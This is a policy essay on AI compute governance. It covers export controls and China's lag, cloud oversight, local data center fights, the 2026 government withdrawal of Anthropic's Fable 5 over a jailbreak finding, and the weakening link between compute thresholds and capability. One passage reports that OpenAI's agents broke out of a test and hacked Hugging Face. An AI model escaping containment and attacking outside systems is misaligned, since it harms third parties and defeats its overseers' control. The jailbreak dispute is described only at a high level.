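### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading models, by the available measurements. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months.

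These comparisons are an imperfect guide to the gap between the two countries. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, which makes it look better than it is in ordinary use.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead in AI at six to nine months. But Stanford researchers wrote in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", which the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* treats as a warning.

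### Did the controls fail?

If the purpose was to keep Chinese developers far from the frontier, the controls have failed so far. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, yet Moonshot's model is only about three months behind the frontier. Followers can learn from published research and the leaders' models, so they don't need to repeat all the leaders' experiments. Chinese developers also got around the controls on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling and foreign rentals together supplied about half of China's compute.

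But the gap might have been smaller without the controls, or Chinese developers might even have taken the lead. They clearly wanted more Nvidia chips than they could buy legally. CNAS reports that of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. However, the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so the shortage may not have been severe then.

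The controls may also take years to have their full effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. Such chips fall further behind with each new generation.

Comparing the best models could also miss much of the effect. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is nine times as much compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A country with more compute can run more AI systems at once, to speed up research and to do other work. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips for serving customers could help explain this, but so could lower prices in China.

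There is therefore fairly good evidence that the controls have limited how much AI China can run, but only weak evidence that they have made its best models worse. The November rule will help test whether they have. If compute has been holding Chinese developers back, a large loss of rented chips should widen the gap once they release models trained after February 2027. If the gap stays at three months, chips were probably not the main constraint. H200 sales could spoil this test by replacing the lost compute. But if Chinese companies buy as many H200s as the US allows, they are presumably short of compute. Low sales would be harder to interpret, since Beijing might have discouraged the purchases.

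Training records for the leading Chinese models would provide more direct evidence. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on tens of thousands of smuggled or rented Blackwells, the weakness was in the rules or their enforcement, and stricter controls could still make a difference. If it needed only a few thousand older chips bought legally, even perfect enforcement would have done little to stop it.

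## What can a government do with the data centers on its own soil?

Export controls limit which foreign companies get advanced chips, but an American company can buy as many as it can afford and use them to train any model it likes. Most of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, so the controls don't affect much of AI development. To govern AI development within the country, officials can enlist the cloud companies that run data centers, withhold the permits and electricity that new sites need, or give orders directly to developers.

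### Cloud companies as overseers

Many developers rent their computers from a cloud company, as Anthropic does from Amazon. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares such companies to airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records on them and sometimes refuse to let them board. It proposes four similar roles for them. As a securer, the cloud company protects its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it stores data on who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they told regulators. As an enforcer, it refuses service to customers who break the rules, for example by starting a huge training run without notifying the government.

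Record keeping is the easiest task for a government to require of cloud companies, because they already collect most of the data to bill their customers. Security is harder. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the usual protections would stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. A cloud company can easily enforce a rule by closing a customer's account, but it can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which it normally doesn't do.

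### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies learn a fair amount about a customer's work without reading any of it. The table summarizes the findings of Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six of these companies.

| Information | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
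| Activity of the whole cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Activity inside each machine: how busy the chips and their memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Code and training data | Which model it is and what it learned from | The cloud company normally doesn't see them |

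Billing records alone can rule out a large training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Even if every chip ran at full speed on 8-bit numbers, they would perform only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 executive order required notification. The customer could have reached that level only by renting about as many chips again from another provider.

If the customer had enough chips to reach the limit, the cloud company would have to work out what the customer was using them for. Frontier training keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate. The chips communicate with each other in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. Software can learn to recognize such differences. Heim and colleagues cite a program that was 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart across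 ten kinds of model.

That accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and had no reason to hide anything. Even 95% may not be good enough. If 10 of a company's 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs, and the program wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 50 false alarms for 10 real cases. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing, software check the declarations, and people investigate doubtful cases. A customer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, as money launderers split deposits to avoid a bank's reporting limit.

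The proposal also works best when the cloud company and the developer are different firms, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, but these companies would be reporting on themselves, and regulators already rely too much on developers' own figures.

### The plan to identify customers

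In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also required the companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the rule to American customers who used frontier-scale computing, since a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company.

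Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and appears not to have finished it since. The revocation ended the plan to require reports on training runs but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still require identity checks on foreign customers.

Customer checks have returned through export controls. The November 2026 rule requires data centers abroad to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, but it does not require this of data centers in the United States.

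### Permits, electricity and water

A new data center needs land with the right zoning, a grid connection, usually water for cooling, and air-pollution permits for its backup generators. In the United States, towns and counties decide most zoning questions, and state regulators set the terms on which utilities sell electricity. Any one of them can stop a site by refusing.

The grid connection is often the most powerful of these controls, because large data centers need so much electricity. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped new data centers from connecting around Dublin for about four years from late 2021. Regulators can also set conditions. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator made new data centers served by AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers don't pay for power lines built for the data centers. A Texas law from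 the same year requires data centers and other new users that need at least 75 megawatts to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

Texas can shut off large new data centers, but the law allows this only to protect the grid. It would also be a poor way to stop a dangerous model, because it would shut off everything in the building while copies of the model kept running elsewhere.

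The federal government has mostly wanted more data centers. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up data center permits and to offer federal land for building them.

### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). These places are not typical of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organized against a project. Even so, the industry would probably not have lost so consistently if only a few activists opposed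 data centers.

Opponents of data centers mostly cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company can meet these objections by paying for its own power lines or using a cooling system that needs less water, and then train any model it likes. A town council also has no practical way to judge a model's dangers, and would probably lose in court if it tried to make safety tests a condition of a building permit.

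Some state legislators want to stop data center construction statewide. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centers in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Legislators in New York, Georgia and other states have introduced similar bills.

In Congress, too, the debate is mainly about electricity costs. In September 2026 the House passed a bill with wide bipartisan support to protect households from energy costs caused by data centers. Senate Democrats blocked it on September 30 because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The vote to advance it was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed.

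Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed using data center construction as leverage over AI. Their bill would halt new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI, including a requirement that AI products be reviewed before release. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action in the Senate after March 25, 2026, the day Sanders introduced the bill.

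### Whether refusal slows AI or moves it

If one place rejects a data center, the developer can often build it elsewhere or change the design. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, whose developer had planned to use the city's water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity supply that December.

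Developers can also build in another country. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power. Many companies built instead in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, so it would probably have attracted some of them anyway.

Refusals do delay developers. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But the total includes projects that went ahead later, and a developer who loses one site may build the same data center fifty miles away. So far, local opposition has probably slowed particular projects much more than AI as a whole. That would change if communities with spare electricity also began to refuse data centers, because developers would have to wait for new power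 plants and transmission lines.

A government's power over a data center depends on which country it is in. The US federal government keeps all its power over a project that moves from Arizona to Texas, but if the project moves to the Persian Gulf, the government loses its authority over the site and has to rely on its power over the chips and over any American company that owns or uses the data center.

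### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful model for general use, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

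Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The dispute was about "jailbreaking", or getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out both sides a few days later. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a working cyberweapon possible. The partner was reportedly Amazon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused.

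Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It added that if officials recalled a model over every such finding, they would halt nearly all new models.

Outsiders can't settle this because the government never published its evidence. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. The Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This makes it harder to believe that security was the only motive. The danger may still have been real, since Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little to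 gain from raising a false alarm.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the method Amazon had found. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick warned that he could restore the controls if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments.

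### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which officials send to notify a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and officials don't have to publish it or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

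The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians. But the main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks Fable a question. The weights stay on a server, and the user receives only an answer. BIS had long advised that remote access is not an export, and Congress would have little need for the pending Remote Access Security Act if remote access already counted as one.

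Inside the United States, the government had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as such a release. Its best evidence is that giving a foreigner a program's source code, which people can read, counts as a release, but giving them the version that a computer runs does not. The rule makes this distinction even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from the second version. The government could answer that rivals can train copycat models on Fable's answers, but that, like reconstructing source code, is a slow way to extract something the user never received.

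Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument, that a model's answer might itself be an export if it contained working attack software, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. This seems to be the government's best case, but it covers only particular answers, and the letter restricted whole models. Employees who handle the weights are a separate case, because giving a foreigner the weights probably is a release.

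Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again.

### Why the order needed no chips

The June order is the strongest action the US government is known to have taken against an American AI developer, and it did not involve control of any chips. Officials did not ask Amazon to turn off its servers or Nvidia to withhold supplies. Either would have worked less well. Closing Anthropic's Amazon account would have affected all of the company's models, whereas Anthropic could switch off two of them and leave the rest running.

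The order worked because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law, and because it had not published Fable's weights. If it had, people would have kept using their own copies. The US government has similar power over Facebook, an American company that runs its service on its own servers, although constitutional limits on controlling speech make that power harder to use. A government's power over a domestic company therefore depends little on the special hardware that AI needs.

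Chips mattered indirectly. Few of Fable's users could have run so large a model themselves, so most depended on Anthropic's access to data centers. The government had also developed its practice of sending secret license letters that took effect immediately largely through its controls on chips.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much less strict process. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it does not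 authorize mandatory licensing.

Cooperation with the government soon began to look less voluntary. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners on June 26, while Fable was still unavailable. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need government approval in practice, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI's behavior supports the argument, since the company gave up the launch it wanted at a time when refusing would have been risky. It is still unclear what would happen to a company that refused today, because Anthropic is the only known case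 and the June order concerned a model already on sale.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the think tank's Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still secret, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

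Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a law of this kind on July 23, 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

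## How long does a limit on computing stay tied to a model's abilities?

A law on powerful AI models has to define which models it covers. Several laws do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests look for known dangers and can miss others.

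A threshold works only while the amount of computing correlates with a model's abilities. That correlation has become much weaker since lawmakers chose the current thresholds.

### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force |
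| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training runs, security measures and the results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

The European threshold is a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no unusual risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below it. California's threshold is firmer, because a model below 10²⁶ is not a "frontier model". Legislators narrowed the California bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the threshold and raising the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025).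 Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A compute threshold decides which models a law covers, but not which events a developer has to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The incident was reportable in Europe, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warns that future ones may not be.

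Officials can update the thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. In California, only legislators can change the figure, because they dropped a plan to let the Attorney General adjust the definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, due by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, will advise on whether to change it.

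Whether a regulator should raise or lower a computing threshold depends on what it wants to supervise. As companies buy more chips, more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to supervise only the few leading developers therefore has to raise the threshold over time, while one who worries about a particular ability, such as designing pathogens, has to lower it as that ability takes less computing to achieve.

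### Kaplan's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

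An Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. California's SB 53 also counts those later stages, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the law probably doesn't require them for the models outside that definition. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of those models.

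Kaplan wrote only "most", and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to about a third. If he is right, a developer starting today would need around 10²⁶ to match Fable 5, and California's threshold is close to the computing needed for the most dangerous models now on sale, though it would not stay close for long.

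backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of those proposals assume that only large, visible clusters can train a dangerous model. Another commenter drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects are easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That seems the better reading, since 10²⁶ operations still take a lot of chips.

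### How many chips 10²⁶ operations take

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Doing 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $140 million.

The number changes with the assumptions, but not by much. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues use, the developer needs about 43,000 chips. A run of six months instead of three needs half as many. So does a run that uses 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast. (Export rules weight operations by bit length, but compute thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.)

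The speed at which better methods reduce the number of operations matters more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, and estimates that the computing needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the original model with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. After two years the requirement would have fallen 36-fold, to about 900 H100s and $4 million.

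Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses threefold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) includes an older figure, a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which AI speeds up the research.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenth of the chips is enough | H100s needed after two years |
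|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4 years 5 months | 11,400 |
| 3-fold | 2 years 1 month | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 1 year 3 months | 900 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 320 |

Better chips add to this effect. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 30% a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Nvidia's B300 does a little over twice as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, so 400 B300s could replace the 900 H100s.

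Limits on chips become outdated in the same way as limits on training. The November 2026 export rule lets a data center abroad rent about 760 H100s to a Chinese-owned company without a license. In 90 days, those chips could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of Europe's threshold and a fortieth of California's. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year for two years, the same chips could do in 90 days what would take 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations today.

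The calculation probably understates the difficulty for small developers. It counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before it. It assumes that everyone learns the better methods, though the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. It also assumes that a method saves as much in a small run as in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little at small scale and more as training grows. He uses invented numbers to illustrate this with mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. It might save 10% of the computing in a tiny run but make a large run four times as efficient. A developer with 900 chips would then get less than the full 36-fold gain.

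Still, every estimate shows the compute needed for a given ability falling, so a fixed threshold for that ability goes out of date within a few years at most. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than its predecessors. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, a highly promising measure. A regulator could calculate it only if developers revealed those methods, which they guard more closely than their chip counts.

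### Reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without any change to its pretraining.

Kaplan's evidence for this comes from a debate about a different kind of limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied with a comparison of OpenAI's models, using scores from Anthropic's internal index of general ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes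 the comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train to reason, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but the extra pretraining raised its score only 10 points above GPT-4o's. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

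A compute threshold is less vulnerable than a loss limit because it can count both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as California's and Europe's do. But in 2024, when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training, it added far more ability per operation than pretraining did, so a threshold based on earlier models became too high. The effect shows up in the overall pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers began to focus on reinforcement learning at roughly that time.

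This effect may weaken as reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, grows. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Gains from training on that scale require substantial computing, so a computing threshold captures them again.

Kaplan also objects that under any rule covering only pretraining, companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

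### More computing for each answer

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more computing for inference. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can make many attempts and have another program pick the best. None of this computing counts toward a training threshold.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that a model below the training threshold might become as powerful as one above it by using more inference. He cited results on a set of reasoning puzzles, where performance kept rising as the computing used for each task increased 10,000-fold. He doubted that an older model such as GPT-4 could make good use of that much. Ord considered a second, lower training threshold for systems that also use a lot of inference, but then the same model could be legal for one customer and regulated for another.

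Newer models seem better at using extra computing. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some keep improving with more computing per task than they used on any one task during training. Until recently, gains ended at roughly that maximum. These continued gains make safety tests harder to interpret, because a tester with a small computing budget could find a model harmless when a user with a larger budget would not.

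Unlike better training methods, extra inference takes more chip time every time the model is used. If a task normally takes one H100 an hour, at $2 an hour, using 10,000 times as much computing costs about $20,000. A criminal group might pay that for one attack, but a company could not afford it for each of a million customers. Extra inference therefore weakens thresholds for training while making large stocks of chips more valuable.

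### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model gets many of the benefits of the stronger one's training without repeating it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on examples written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard high school math competition. When DeepSeek instead put a model of the same size through extensive reinforcement learning, that model solved 47%. That same winter, Stanford researchers and colleagues got strong math results from a model of this size by training it on 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

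The method also works without the consent of the stronger model's owner. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

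Distillation is a problem for thresholds because most of the computing went into training another model. The EU AI Act partly deals with this by counting the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. That works when a company distills its own model, but if the data come from a rival's chatbot, the developer may not know how much computing produced them.

### Released weights

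Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no training compute. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading closed models, so people can still get fairly recent abilities under a limit on training, as long as some developer publishes its model's weights.

Fine-tuning such a model (training it further for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining, according to Ansari. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴, about what 320 H100s can do in 90 days, and many useful changes need far less. European guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. That limit spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but a person who removes a model's safeguards will almost never come near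 it.

The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In November 2026, a report for the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

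### Training across scattered sites

Ordinary training keeps thousands of chips in constant contact, so developers put them in one building. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that reduces the need for this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then all the sites combine their changes and start again from the result. They exchange data hundreds of times less often than in ordinary training.

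The startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. Based on the size of the model and its data, the run took an estimated 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Large companies can spread much larger training runs across their sites because they own fast connections between them. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could work on the same training run.

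Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many locations than pretraining. Most of the work consists of a model attempting tasks, and separate computers can run these attempts independently and send back the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, using computers contributed from around the world.

Spreading a training run across several sites takes at least as many chips as doing it at one, and usually somewhat more. The same legal threshold applies, but inspectors would have to notice that several small sites were working together. So far this is mainly a future concern, since a developer with 30,000 chips rarely has a reason to hide them in small groups unless it faces a strict limit.

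### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in 2024, when the US reporting order was still in force. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. In a passage that Ansari quotes, she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, and to gains from inference and better data. Cohere builds models and had reasons to dislike regulation.

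Her predictions about compute and ability have held up well, but the conclusions she drew from them were less convincing. Heim and Koessler had argued that a threshold should only be a first filter, used to pick out models for closer testing. A filter can miss some dangerous models and still be useful, especially if the alternative is to test every model. But Kaplan's disclosure is a problem even for a first filter, because one set at 10²⁶ would now miss most of the new models from a leading company.

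### Why a limit can still hold back the leaders

Better methods help developers with many chips as well as those with few. If two companies learn of the same sixfold improvement, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective compute. Davidson's point about scale suggests that the larger company may gain more.

A given advantage in hardware does last less time when methods improve faster. Suppose a follower can use only a tenth of the leader's training compute, and both have the same methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, the follower matches the leader's current model in about 15 months. If they improve threefold a year, it takes about 25 months.

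The best Chinese models are much less than 15 months behind, although China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. Distillation and published research may explain part of this, but Kaplan's figure suggests a simpler explanation, that China has enough chips for a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 H100s, just over 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. A country's total compute matters less for a single training run than for how many experiments its developers can try and how many customers they can serve.

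A cap on training compute would slow the leading companies but not stop them. Without a cap, a company might increase its training compute fourfold a year while its methods improved sixfold, so its effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. If a law froze its training runs at 10²⁶ operations, only the sixfold growth would remain. Ability tends to rise by a similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so the company would progress a little over half as fast. The slowdown might be smaller for Anthropic, since Kaplan says recent progress has come mostly from better algorithms rather than more computing.

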